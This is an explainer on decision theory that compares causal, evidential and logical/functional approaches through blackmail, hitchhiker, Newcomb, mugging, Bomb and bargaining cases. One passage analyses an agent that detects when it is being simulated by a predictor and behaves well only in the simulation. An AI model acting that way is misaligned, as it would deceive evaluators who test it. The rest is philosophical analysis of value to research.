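- if the agent has committed to refusing, nine in ten of these blackmailers foresee it and stay away, while the tenth makes the threat by mistake
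- the demand is $100 million and the damage is $150 million
- deleting old copies costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a blackmailer obtaining one from 2% to 0.5%

If the agent does nothing, the chance of a threat is 2% × 1/2 = 1%, and its expected loss is $1 million. If it commits to refusing, an outside observer would put the chance of a threat at 0.1% and the expected loss at $150,000. But if a CDT agent is sure the old code will lead blackmailers to expect payment, it thinks the chance will still be 1% after it commits, so it expects committing to lose it $1.5 million.

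| | Expected cost, according to the observer | Expected cost, according to the CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Commit to refusing | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Delete old copies | $450,000 | $450,000 |

With these numbers, the CDT agent would delete the old copies and save $550,000 on average. It would not make the commitment, although the observer thinks the commitment would save even more.

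If the chance that a blackmailer obtained a snapshot were one in a million instead of 2%, the expected loss from doing nothing would be only $50. The practical objection would then be right, and the agent could reasonably ignore the problem. But we can't assume the risk is this low just because such cases seem unusual. Soares and Fallenstein stress that anyone with the original code can create such a case deliberately. A blackmailer can also use the same snapshot more than once or sell copies of it.

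### Would an agent that had stopped following CDT be safe?

A CDT agent won't turn itself into a full LDT agent, but it might become one in another way, for example if its programmers replace its decision procedure. One proposal is for an agent to act as if it had committed itself before anyone obtained its code. A supporter claimed that such an agent would refuse in Retro Blackmail even if it had once followed CDT and the researcher had its original code.

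The agent's refusal prevents the release of the virus only if the researcher foresees it. If something in the original code led the agent to adopt LDT, such as a learning method that would predictably end there, a full simulation would show this. If the programmers changed the agent themselves, the researcher would have to predict that decision too, or check the agent afterwards. A researcher who simulated only the original program would see it pay, and so would release the virus. Refusing would then cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million.

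Suppose the researcher has a probability *f* of foreseeing the agent's new way of deciding. Refusing then has an expected loss of (1 − *f*) × $150 million, while paying always loses $100 million, so refusing is better if *f* is above one-third. The threshold is the same for the CDT agent that might be checked on after its change, but an LDT agent also counts the possibility that the researcher worked out the change from old information, whereas a CDT agent counts only forecasts that its change could causally affect.

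If the agent knows for certain that the researcher didn't foresee the change, versions of the logical view may differ on whether it should pay. An agent that always acts as if it had committed earlier will refuse and lose the extra $50 million. An agent that considers only what depends on its current decision procedure has a reason to pay, because the researcher was predicting a different procedure. An LDT agent may therefore be safer from someone who understands its past well than from someone who knows only that it used to follow CDT.

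How much predictor error an agent can tolerate also depends on the size of the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. An agent that pays is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while one that refuses is blackmailed by mistake 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. An agent following their functional decision theory therefore refuses, even when it is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer wrongly predicted it would pay.

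If mistaken threats were slightly more common, at just over 0.1%, paying would be cheaper than refusing. In Retro Blackmail, the demand is two-thirds of the damage, so refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than two-thirds of agents who refuse are threatened anyway. A blackmailer with an unreliable old snapshot of the agent can therefore make paying cheaper by demanding a small enough sum.

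## Can a predictor target what an agent will become?

An old copy of an agent's code helps a blackmailer only if he can work out from it how the agent will behave later, perhaps after the agent has changed several times. Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a stranded traveller can't make a believable promise, is a well-known example of predicting a person's later self.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert and the only other driver is a stranger. He offers her a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. A blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies, and he never does anything he knows will be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise once he was home. The driver can see this too, so she refuses, and he spends the night in the desert.

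Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes the later, life-or-death version, in which the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains why a CDT agent dies in this scenario. Once the agent is in town, nothing it does can put it back in the desert, so it will keep its money. It knows this while still in the desert, so it can't honestly say that it will pay.

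Being a payer can be better even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose the fare is $1,000, the passenger values his life at $1,000,000, and the driver judges payers and refusers correctly with the same probability, *a*. A payer can expect *a* × $999,000, and a refuser can expect (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000, so the payer does better if *a* is above about 50.03%.

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent makes a choice no matter what the predictor forecast. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver takes the hitchhiker to town only if she expects him to pay her once they arrive. If she leaves him behind, nobody finds out whether she was right. She is forecasting what he would do in a situation that may never arise. A blackmailer makes the same kind of forecast when he doesn't send a threat because he has decided it wouldn't work.

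An LDT passenger pays. Some defenders of LDT justify this by splitting the problem into two cases. If the driver would have rescued him whatever he was going to do, he would be better off keeping the money. If her forecast depended on what he would do, she leaves refusers in the desert, so he can't refuse and still be rescued. A critic can reply that a passenger who refuses in town shows that he is in the first case, where refusing does him no harm. Defenders of LDT answer that his choice doesn't control how the driver made her forecast.

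On this view, a passenger has reason to pay only to the extent that the forecast depends on the passenger, however often it is right. A driver who reads 95% of passengers correctly and tosses a coin for the others is right 97.5% of the time, but the extra 2.5% is luck and gives nobody a reason to pay.

### Three things a driver could predict

The driver could base her forecast on:

- the passenger's present dispositions, such as whether he sincerely intends to pay
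- the later agent, who will stand at the cash machine after whatever he has learned or felt on the way
- an abstract procedure that the present and later agents both carry out, such as CDT

These can lead to different answers. In the table below, the first driver reads the passenger's present intentions, the second foresees what the passenger will be like in town, and the third knows only which decision theory the passenger follows.

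| Passenger | First driver | Second driver | Third driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, but sincerely intends to pay because he hasn't thought ahead | Rescues him | Leaves him | Leaves him |
| Follows CDT and intends to refuse, but will pay out of gratitude after the drive | Leaves him | Rescues him | Leaves him |
| Follows LDT throughout | Rescues him | Rescues him | Rescues him |

Only the second driver never makes a mistake. The first driver would also find Parfit's passenger easy to predict, because the passenger knows himself well enough that his intentions match what he will do.

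An agent that is safe today can still be exploited through what it will become. Suppose an artificial agent refuses all threats, but its owners plan to install an update next month that will make it follow CDT. A blackmailer who studied only today's agent would leave it alone, but one who knew about the update could time a threat to arrive afterward. The agent's present refusal protects it only if it can prevent the update or if the blackmailer doesn't know about the update.

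A predictor can use information about an earlier version of an agent to target a later one. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher uses old source code to try to predict the agent that will receive the demand.

### Omega and Omicron

A decision theory is usually easier to predict than a person, because it contains much less. One defender of LDT illustrates this with two imaginary predictors. Omega, as logical decision theorists usually call Newcomb's predictor, can foresee everything a person will do, including what he would draw if handed a pencil. Her little sister Omicron can't predict what he would draw, but she can tell whether he will one-box.

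What a person draws depends on his memories, his mood and whatever he is thinking about. But he can reduce Newcomb's problem to a few numbers and a rule for comparing them, which keeps most of his personality out of the decision. Two strangers might also do the same short calculation in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it. They would probably fail to draw identical pictures, even if someone offered them a bonus for doing so.

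On this view, a person's decision algorithm controls Omicron's forecast, but the person does not, since he is only one of the places where that algorithm runs. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and bet on the answer. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime and repeats your division as one step. It would be odd to say that their longer calculation decided your bet. Similarly, a whole person is a longer calculation than the one Omicron looked at.

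An algorithm can influence events from before a person was born if someone had already worked out what it recommends, but the person can't influence anything that happened before the first exact copy of him existed.

A critic suggested that people control the output of their own algorithms. The defender replied that the algorithm controls the person, since he follows LDT and could not make it recommend two-boxing however hard he tried. But he accepted that this is less true of someone still undecided between CDT and LDT. That person's decision may depend on their character and on which arguments they have just heard, so Omicron may be unable to predict it.

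A reader of their exchange added the caveat that Omicron gives an undecided person no incentive to become a one-boxer if she can neither foresee nor observe whether that person will adopt CDT or LDT, even if she knows what each theory recommends.

To see why, let *g* be the probability that Omicron guesses that he will adopt LDT and so fills the opaque box. Her guess is unrelated to his decision, so his expected winnings are:

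- if he adopts LDT: *g* × $1,000,000
- if he adopts CDT: *g* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Adopting CDT is worth $1,000 more. An EDT agent would agree, because the choice of theory is not evidence about the guess.

Someone who already follows LDT should calculate differently. Omicron has worked out what LDT recommends, and she fills the box only if she guesses LDT and LDT recommends one-boxing. If it recommended two-boxing, the box would always be empty and he would get $1,000. One-boxing is worth *g* × $1,000,000, so he should one-box if *g* is above 0.1%. The predictor can therefore give a committed LDT agent a reason to one-box without giving an undecided person a reason to adopt LDT.

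The caveat applies only if Omicron can't predict which theory he will choose. If she can predict this with more than 50.05% accuracy, becoming a one-boxer is better news than becoming a two-boxer. If she checks which theory he has adopted before she fills the box, even CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer.

### Drawing the targets as a graph

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which separate a choice from whatever produces it. These graphs add a second node to the one each variable has in an ordinary causal graph. The second node, called the variable's mechanism, sets how likely each value is given the variable's other causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule.

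Newcomb's problem then has these arrows:

- from the decision rule to the choice
- from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the forecast, and from there to the forecast
- from the choice and the forecast to the payoff

An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about its rule, and therefore about the forecast. A CDT agent imagines setting the choice from outside, which removes the causal link from the rule to the choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about the forecast. An agent following functional decision theory imagines setting the rule itself, which changes both the choice and the forecast.

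MacDermott and colleagues consider only one decision at a time, but we can extend the idea to the hitchhiker. Draw a node for his rule in the desert, another for what happens on the drive, and a third for his rule in town. Arrows run from the first two to the third, and from the third to whether he pays. The driver's forecast is a further node, and its incoming arrows depend on what she is predicting:

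- If she reads his present dispositions, an arrow runs from the desert rule to the forecast.
- If she foresees the later agent, no arrow can run from the town rule to the forecast, because the town rule comes later. The two match because both depend on the desert rule, and because she knows enough about the drive.
- If she predicts from an abstract procedure, we add a node for it, with arrows to both rules and to the forecast.

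Changing only the town rule, for instance by bribing the passenger when he arrives, would not affect the forecast, whereas changing the abstract procedure would change both. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with arrows for this last kind of effect "logical-causal", to distinguish it from one that shows only physical causes.

Separate nodes also help explain what makes a forecast accurate. Suppose an agent facing two transparent boxes decides to one-box only if the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes only that box, so either forecast of the agent's choice is wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the forecast depend on the agent's rule. The predictor asks what the agent would do if it saw the million, which has a definite answer even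 if the agent never sees it. The driver can likewise ask what the passenger would do in town.

Sjölander also uses separate variables for the agent's decision theory and its model of the world. Together they determine the act, so knowing an agent's theory isn't always enough to predict what it will do. It is enough in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it believes about their contents. In the Adversarial Offer, a CDT buyer's choice of box depends on his beliefs, so Omicron might do no better than chance if it knew only his theory.

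The arrows from the abstract procedure are the hardest to justify. We could in principle learn what an act causes by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording the results. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn from observation and experiment what would happen if a procedure gave a different output everywhere.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a system runs?

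Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies functional decision theory wherever several systems implement the same mathematical function. To use the theory, we therefore need to know when two physical systems implement the same function.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there may be no fact about whether two machines compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the two calculators compute different functions. If it means "positive" there, they compute the same function and write the answer differently. Neither machine physically differs between the two cases, so MacAskill concludes that whether they compute the same function depends on how we interpret their outputs.

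The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it, so functional decision theory would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another. Looser standards of sameness also cause a problem, because under many accounts of computation a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of box.

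Schwarz's objection, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, would remain even if we could always tell when two algorithms were the same. Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. This supposition is mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the theory actually recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would let us derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that the theory's developers admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

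Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". That could be true, since such agents could exist, and it would be only about the agent itself, not everyone who has ever followed the same theory.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father followed functional decision theory (FDT) in the same situation. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT tells him to have children. Schwarz notes that followers of causal decision theory (CDT) would live much better lives in this case.

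### A mapping that can be tested

Under a proposal called pragmatic FDT, the agent looks for a mapping between its own decision process and some process in the world, and asks whether it can test and use that mapping. It doesn't try to settle whether the two algorithms are really the same.

Let *f* be the agent's decision process, which turns inputs into choices, and let *g* be the predictor's model of it. Let *φ* be a reversible way of relabelling inputs and outputs. The mapping holds if:

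*g*(*x*) = *φ*(*f*(*φ*⁻¹(*x*)))

We translate the model's input into the agent's terms, see what the agent does, and translate the answer back. MacAskill's calculators pass this test easily, because *φ* leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the output. The mapping doesn't have to cover everything either system does. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it is enough to know that both players will cooperate or both will defect.

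The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and what that is worth.
2. It searches for mappings that are probably true.
3. For each one, it finds the best way to decide if the matching process will follow suit, allowing for the chance that the mapping is false.
4. If the best of these is worth more than the CDT option, it decides that way. Otherwise it follows CDT.

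Suppose the agent expects Newcomb's opaque box to be empty if there is no mapping to the predictor's model. CDT recommends two-boxing, which is then worth $1,000. If the mapping holds with probability *m*, one-boxing is worth *m* × $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes if *m* is above 0.1%.

Ordinary evidence can support a mapping. Two computers running the same code will normally give the same answers, although a hardware fault could make them differ. Two programs that sort a list by different methods produce the same list. When we can't look inside a system, we can feed it many inputs and look for one where it behaves differently from the agent. If somebody claims to be a predictor, we can check their record and run randomised trials to see whether they respond to how people decide or to something that merely correlates with it.

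This is a good answer to MacAskill's worry about the US economy, because nobody has proposed a mapping between the economy and a person's choices that the person could use. It answers Schwarz less completely. An agent still has to consider choices it will not make, and could reach a contradiction if it reasoned about them for long enough. The proposal limits in advance how far the agent may reason. By the proposal's own account, the agent would also fail against a predictor that rewarded it for taking its second-best option.

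### From nationality to a full simulation

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory treats a forecast based on the agent's algorithm very differently from a mere correlation, even though a series of small changes could turn one into the other. At some point, a tiny change would switch the theory's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much. Pragmatic FDT answers this objection with a series of predictors.

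The series starts with a predictor who bases her predictions on nationality. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box, and she fills the box for every Scot. The agent's decision has no effect on where he comes from, so no mapping is available and he should take both boxes. A Scot who does this gets $1,001,000, but if many Scots did it, the predictor would eventually notice and stop filling their boxes.

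The next predictor is a shrewd person with a good instinct for who will one-box. Her forecast is only weakly connected to how the agent decides. According to the proposal, the agent will usually take both boxes, and she will usually predict this.

This doesn't fit well with the calculation in the third step. If there is even a 1% chance that her forecast follows his decision, one-boxing is worth $10,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing. The advice makes more sense if the clear box holds $500,000, since the chance would then have to be above 50% for one-boxing to be worth more.

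The third predictor runs a full simulation of the agent. The mapping is now obvious, so the agent should one-box.

The calculation also makes the sudden switch less troubling. The value of one-boxing rises gradually as the predictor improves, and the advice changes at the point where the two options are worth the same. An agent that chooses the wrong option near that point therefore loses almost nothing. Any theory that compares expected values has switches like this. MacAskill's objection is stronger against a version of functional decision theory that treats two processes as either running the same algorithm or being unrelated.

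### What if the agent can tell that it is in a simulation?

At the end of the series, the agent is clever enough to tell whether it is inside the predictor's simulation. Its best rule is to one-box if simulated and two-box if real. The simulated agent one-boxes, the predictor fills the box, and the real agent leaves with $1,001,000.

The agent must be very good at telling the difference. Let *s* be the probability that the simulated agent recognises where it is, and *r* the probability that the real one does. If each follows the rule according to where it thinks it is, the real agent expects:

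*s* × $1,000,000 + *r* × $1,000

Always one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 against a perfect simulator. If the real agent never makes a mistake, one-boxing only when the agent thinks it is simulated does better only if the simulated agent mistakes itself for the real one less than once in a thousand times. If the simulated and real agents each recognize their situation 99% of the time (*s* = *r* = 99%), the agent would expect $990,990, less than it would get by always one-boxing.

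An agent that can't tell whether it is real or the predictor's simulation may have a reason to one-box even under CDT. Suppose it gives probability *c* to being the simulation and cares either way about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if *c* is above about 0.1%. An agent might reply that it is conscious and the simulation isn't, so it knows which it is. The argument also gives no reason to one-box against Omicron, who can work out what a simple rule recommends without simulating anybody.

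A predictor can defend herself against agents that detect simulation by making the simulation more convincing or by reading the agent's code without running it. The code would show that the agent one-boxes when simulated and two-boxes when real, so she would leave the box empty. The agent's trick works only if she tests how it behaves in a simulation and wrongly assumes it will behave the same way outside.

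## Does choosing a policy in advance prevent exploitation, and what does it cost?

An agent that takes one box in a simulation and both boxes outside it is following a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. A policy chosen in advance can also protect an agent from threats.

### How does an agent select a policy?

CDT and EDT agents normally look at their situation first and then choose the best act. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that chooses a policy instead. It goes through these steps:

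1. It lists the observations it might make and the acts it could take after each.
2. It combines these into policies. Two possible observations with two acts each give four policies.
3. It estimates how well each policy would do, using what it believed before it made any of the observations.
4. It picks the best policy, checks what it has actually observed, and does what the policy says.

Such an agent is updateless, because it picks the policy before it updates its beliefs.

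In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent compares a policy of paying, which leads the researcher to release the virus, with a policy of refusing, which doesn't. It adopts the policy of refusing, so it never receives the threat.

The policy protects the agent only because the agent would refuse to pay if it saw the virus, even though refusing would cost it at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein say the agent acts as if it can't tell whether the virus is real or only part of the researcher's prediction.

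Judged in advance, the best policy can't do worse than choosing each act after the observation, because "do whatever looks best at the time" is one of the policies. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents who select policies outperform those who don't. However, success here means having good expected results beforehand, and DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updateless theories succeed trivially by this definition.

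Policies also matter when a predictor tells the agent what it forecasts the agent will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that if the agent would fulfil whichever of two forecasts it heard, the predictor can control it by choosing which one to announce. If the agent would do the opposite of whatever it heard, no announced forecast could be accurate. The agent can therefore limit the predictor's control by deciding in advance how it will respond to each announcement.

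### Why isn't this enough against an old snapshot?

An agent that uses a causal version of policy selection still pays in Retro Blackmail. In step 3, it counts only the effects of adopting a policy, and those don't include the researcher's forecast, which is based on the agent's old code. To avoid the threat, the agent must also assume in step 3 that its decision procedure gives the same recommendation wherever anyone runs it, including in the researcher's analysis of that code.

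An agent that treats the forecast as dependent on its decision procedure can still be exploited if it chooses its act after seeing the virus, because it would then take the virus as given and pay. It could protect itself by committing to refuse, but only if it had the opportunity before the threat came.

| What the agent chooses | What it counts as depending on the choice | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
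|---|---|---|---|
| An act, after observing | Effects only | Pays | Pays |
| A policy | Effects only | Refuses | Pays |
| An act, after observing | Effects and other runs of its procedure | Pays | Refuses only if it commits before the threat |
| A policy | Effects and other runs of its procedure | Refuses | Refuses |

The last row assumes that the original code already contained this way of deciding, or that the researcher can foresee the agent adopting it.

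### Paying after losing a coin toss

The same way of choosing can require an agent to give money away. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100 in return for nothing. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega is honest, and the agent knows all this.

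Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The updateless agent therefore pays after tails. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they already know how the coin landed, although both would have committed to paying before the toss if they could. If Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%.

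This is not exploitation, because Omega loses an average of $4,950 to every agent that pays. But an impostor could tell the same story, always claim that the coin landed tails, and keep the $100. Paying everyone who tells the story is a good policy only if at least about 2% of these games are genuine. An updateless agent that overestimates this share will lose money to impostors.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game without an Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob has an incentive to state his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

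If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always puts the probability of a high card at 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. To keep her high cards secret, she has to lose 25 cents on each low card, even though she could show it and lose nothing.

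In another version of Omega's game, the updateless agent does better however the coin lands. Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that never pays gains nothing. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent that paid would have gained $10,000 if it had kept its $100 this time.

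DiGiovanni doubts that agents who pay in the original game would prosper in practice, because other agents treat an agent well based on what they can observe about it, and a CDT agent can get this benefit by making commitments that others will see. If it had no chance to commit before Omega turned up, paying only loses it money. One commenter answered that CDT agents would then end up with less than LDT agents on average. This is true if Omega rewards agents that would pay, so the practical question is how often anyone makes such offers based on predictions the agent had no chance to influence.

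### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replaces the loss of $100 with death. The agent must take one of two boxes. Right is safe but costs $100. Left is free, but if a predictor forecast that the agent would take Right, it put a bomb in Left.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a version in which the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the bomb. The predictor has already forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face a predictor again.

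CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. Functional decision theory recommends Left, even though the agent then burns to death, because an agent with a policy of taking Left will almost never find a bomb there. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, the risk costs it 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average, while a policy of taking Right costs it almost exactly $100. Right becomes the better policy only if the predictor is wrong more than about once in 10,000 cases.

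MacAskill says this violates a principle that any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, which *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain about its situation and what each act is worth should choose the act worth most. The agent can see the bomb and knows what will happen if it takes Left, so its chances beforehand seem irrelevant.

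### Are some of the payoffs impossible?

One defender of LDT denies that LDT agents pass up guaranteed payoffs. On this view, the theories disagree about which outcomes are possible. When two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist says that cooperating gives up a guaranteed gain. The defender replies that the gain would require one program to defect while the other cooperated, which can't happen. Similarly, if the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker always predicts correctly, nobody can reach town and then refuse to pay.

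The defender compares this to an offer of either a cookie or a bump on the head, with the added information that you will choose the bump. The cookie sounds better, but choosing it would contradict the description of the problem. You can't assume that you would then get the cookie, because the description doesn't cover that case. The description of Parfit's Hitchhiker does cover people who wouldn't pay, since it specifies that they are still in the desert.

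Critics can reply that it is bizarre to stand in a town and suppose that if you refused to pay, you would never have left the desert. The defender grants that this is fair but says the criticism is about how to imagine alternatives, so it doesn't show that LDT agents reject the option they think is best.

The reply works less well for Bomb. Its predictor is fallible, so an agent can see the bomb and still take Left, and it will then burn. So the defender has to add that a tiny chance of error shouldn't completely change what the agent does. That is reasonable before the agent looks in the box. But an agent that has seen the bomb and is about to take Left has overwhelming evidence that this is the rare case in which the predictor was wrong.

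Another reply is that the agent may be inside the predictor's simulation. If the predictor simulates what the agent does on seeing a bomb, then almost every agent that sees one and takes Left is a simulation whose choice keeps the real agent safe. This gives the simulated agent a reason to take Left only if it cares about the real one. An agent that cares only about itself should take Right if it might be real.

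Other critics of Guaranteed Payoffs attack the principle directly. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1. Nobody can force the loser to pay, and the predictor pays only if it expects you would have paid had you lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you keep your dollar when you lose, so you never get paid when you win. If your policy were to pay, you would gain 50 cents per bet on average. A supporter of the principle can recommend committing before the toss to pay, but this doesn't help someone who had no chance to commit.

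### Is Bomb like a ransomware attack?

One defence of functional decision theory compares Bomb to a ransomware threat. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to restore them. If the company refuses, it loses the files, but the criminal also loses what he spent on the attack. He therefore attacks only companies he expects to pay, and almost never attacks one known for refusing. If he attacks such a company by mistake, it still refuses and loses its files.

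Paying the ransom corresponds to taking Right in Bomb, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. On this view, the disaster in Bomb is the downside of a policy that almost always avoids the danger. Critics of functional decision theory judge the act in the one case where things go wrong, while its defenders judge the policy across all cases. The defence concludes that calling one of these standards "rational" doesn't settle which is correct.

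The comparison shows that people already accept some policies that occasionally do great harm. But refusing to pay a ransom may discourage later attacks, and it keeps money from a criminal. Taking Left in Bomb has neither advantage, because the agent will never meet another predictor and MacAskill gives the predictor no motive that taking Left would frustrate. A defender can answer that the policy of taking Left already helped in this encounter by making a bomb extremely unlikely. That benefit matters when we compare policies, but it doesn't help the agent who now sees the bomb.

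### From which earlier standpoint?

Policy selection doesn't determine what an agent should do until we specify which earlier beliefs it should use. Using recent beliefs can leave the agent open to threats. Suppose an agent chooses the policy that looks best each morning and follows it all day. A blackmailer could release a virus late on Monday and give the agent until Tuesday afternoon to pay. On Tuesday morning the agent already knows about the virus, so paying looks like the best policy for the day. It would have refused if it had used its beliefs from Monday morning.

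However, an earlier standpoint isn't always better. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. No-mega makes no request and just pays or doesn't. Now imagine a box that contains one of these predictors. If each is equally likely to come out, the agent's best policy depends on when it judges:

| Standpoint | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing Omega | Best policy |
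|---|---|---|---|
| Before the box is open | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| After Omega comes out, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| After the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

From the first standpoint, paying is better only if the chance of No-mega is below about 33%. An agent that once guessed 50%, with no evidence that No-mega exists, would therefore turn down a profitable game with Omega.

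Choosing a policy early doesn't prevent an agent from learning, since the policy can specify how to respond to new evidence. But the agent's beliefs when it chose the policy determine how much that evidence will change its actions. Someone who has rejected the religion they were raised in might not want to be bound by the policy that looked best to them as a child.

Sometimes an agent has never held the beliefs that would justify adopting a policy in advance. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it pays $10,000 to agents that would have paid in the odd case. An agent that doesn't know the digit might give each case a probability of 1/2 and adopt a policy of paying. But another agent may have calculated the digit years before it heard about Omega. To justify paying, it would have to imagine an earlier self that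 knew about Omega's game but not the digit. It is unclear how much other mathematics this imagined self should know.

Demski and Garrabrant also argue that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self can't have made all its decisions in advance. Even when the situations are foreseeable, there are soon too many policies to handle. With 20 possible observations and two possible acts after each, there are more than a million.

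One suggestion is to choose a different standpoint for each group of agents that need to coordinate. It should leave out enough information that the agents can cooperate but include enough that they can decide in the time they have. For example, they could use what they all know about one another. This makes the problem more manageable but leaves open what to do when another party would gain from a different standpoint.

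### Commitment races

Just as a reputation for refusing can deter threats, an agent may get a larger share in negotiations if others expect it to insist on one. This can lead to a commitment race, in which each party tries to bind itself before the other does.

For example, suppose two parties are dividing $100. Each can insist on $80 or give way. If both give way, they split the money equally, and if both insist, they fight and each loses $100. The first party's payoffs are:

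| | Second party gives way | Second party insists |
|---|---|---|
| First party gives way | $50 | $20 |
| First party insists | $80 | −$100 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. If the second party sees that the first has committed to insisting, it does better to give way and take $20 than to fight, and the first party gets $80. Each party therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

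Thinking carefully can put a party at a disadvantage. If it works out what the other party will do, it may find that the other has already committed to insisting on its demand, and it will then want to give way. A predictor that foresees this has a reason to commit. Each party can therefore gain by committing before it has thought the matter through, though it may then overlook a fair division that both would have accepted.

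Suppose neither party can observe the other's commitment, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will insist. Insisting is then worth 0.9 × $80 − 0.1 × $100 = $62, while giving way is worth 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $20 = $47. So both insist, and each loses $100. Each calculated correctly but was wrong about how likely the other was to insist. DiGiovanni uses this distinction to explain why very capable agents might still fight when a deal would leave both better off.

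Being updateless can prevent some hasty commitments. An updateless agent can ask what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, and so consider a fair division it hadn't thought of at the time. DiGiovanni argues that the main problem remains, because if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are still playing Chicken without knowing each other's move. Their earlier beliefs may also differ, so they may choose incompatible policies.

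DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, because more agents will accept a fair demand and asking for more is usually riskier. But some agents may have beliefs or goals that make the risk seem worthwhile. A race is also more dangerous if the parties will carry out threats that no longer help them. For example, a threat of nuclear retaliation may deter an attack, but if it fails, carrying it out may only make the disaster worse.

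### Would LDT settle the bargaining?

Two copies of an LDT agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they make the same calculation and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Bargaining is harder because the parties want different deals. They may also calculate differently, even if both follow LDT. DiGiovanni notes that they might describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence or use different shortcuts. If so, one party's decision to give way doesn't necessarily mean the other will too.

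Even a weak connection between the two parties' decisions can matter when fighting would do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, one party thinks there is a 10% chance the other will insist. With these payoffs, it should give way if there is also more than about a 9% chance that the other's procedure is similar enough to make the same choice. But it has to believe that the connection exists. DiGiovanni adds that an agent that could make its decision independent of the other's would have a reason to do so if it was confident the other would give way.

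One proposed solution is for an agent to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. Suppose one party proposes how to split $100, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If the proposer demands $80, the other could accept slightly less than 62.5% of the time. The proposer would then expect less than $50 and would do better to offer an equal split.

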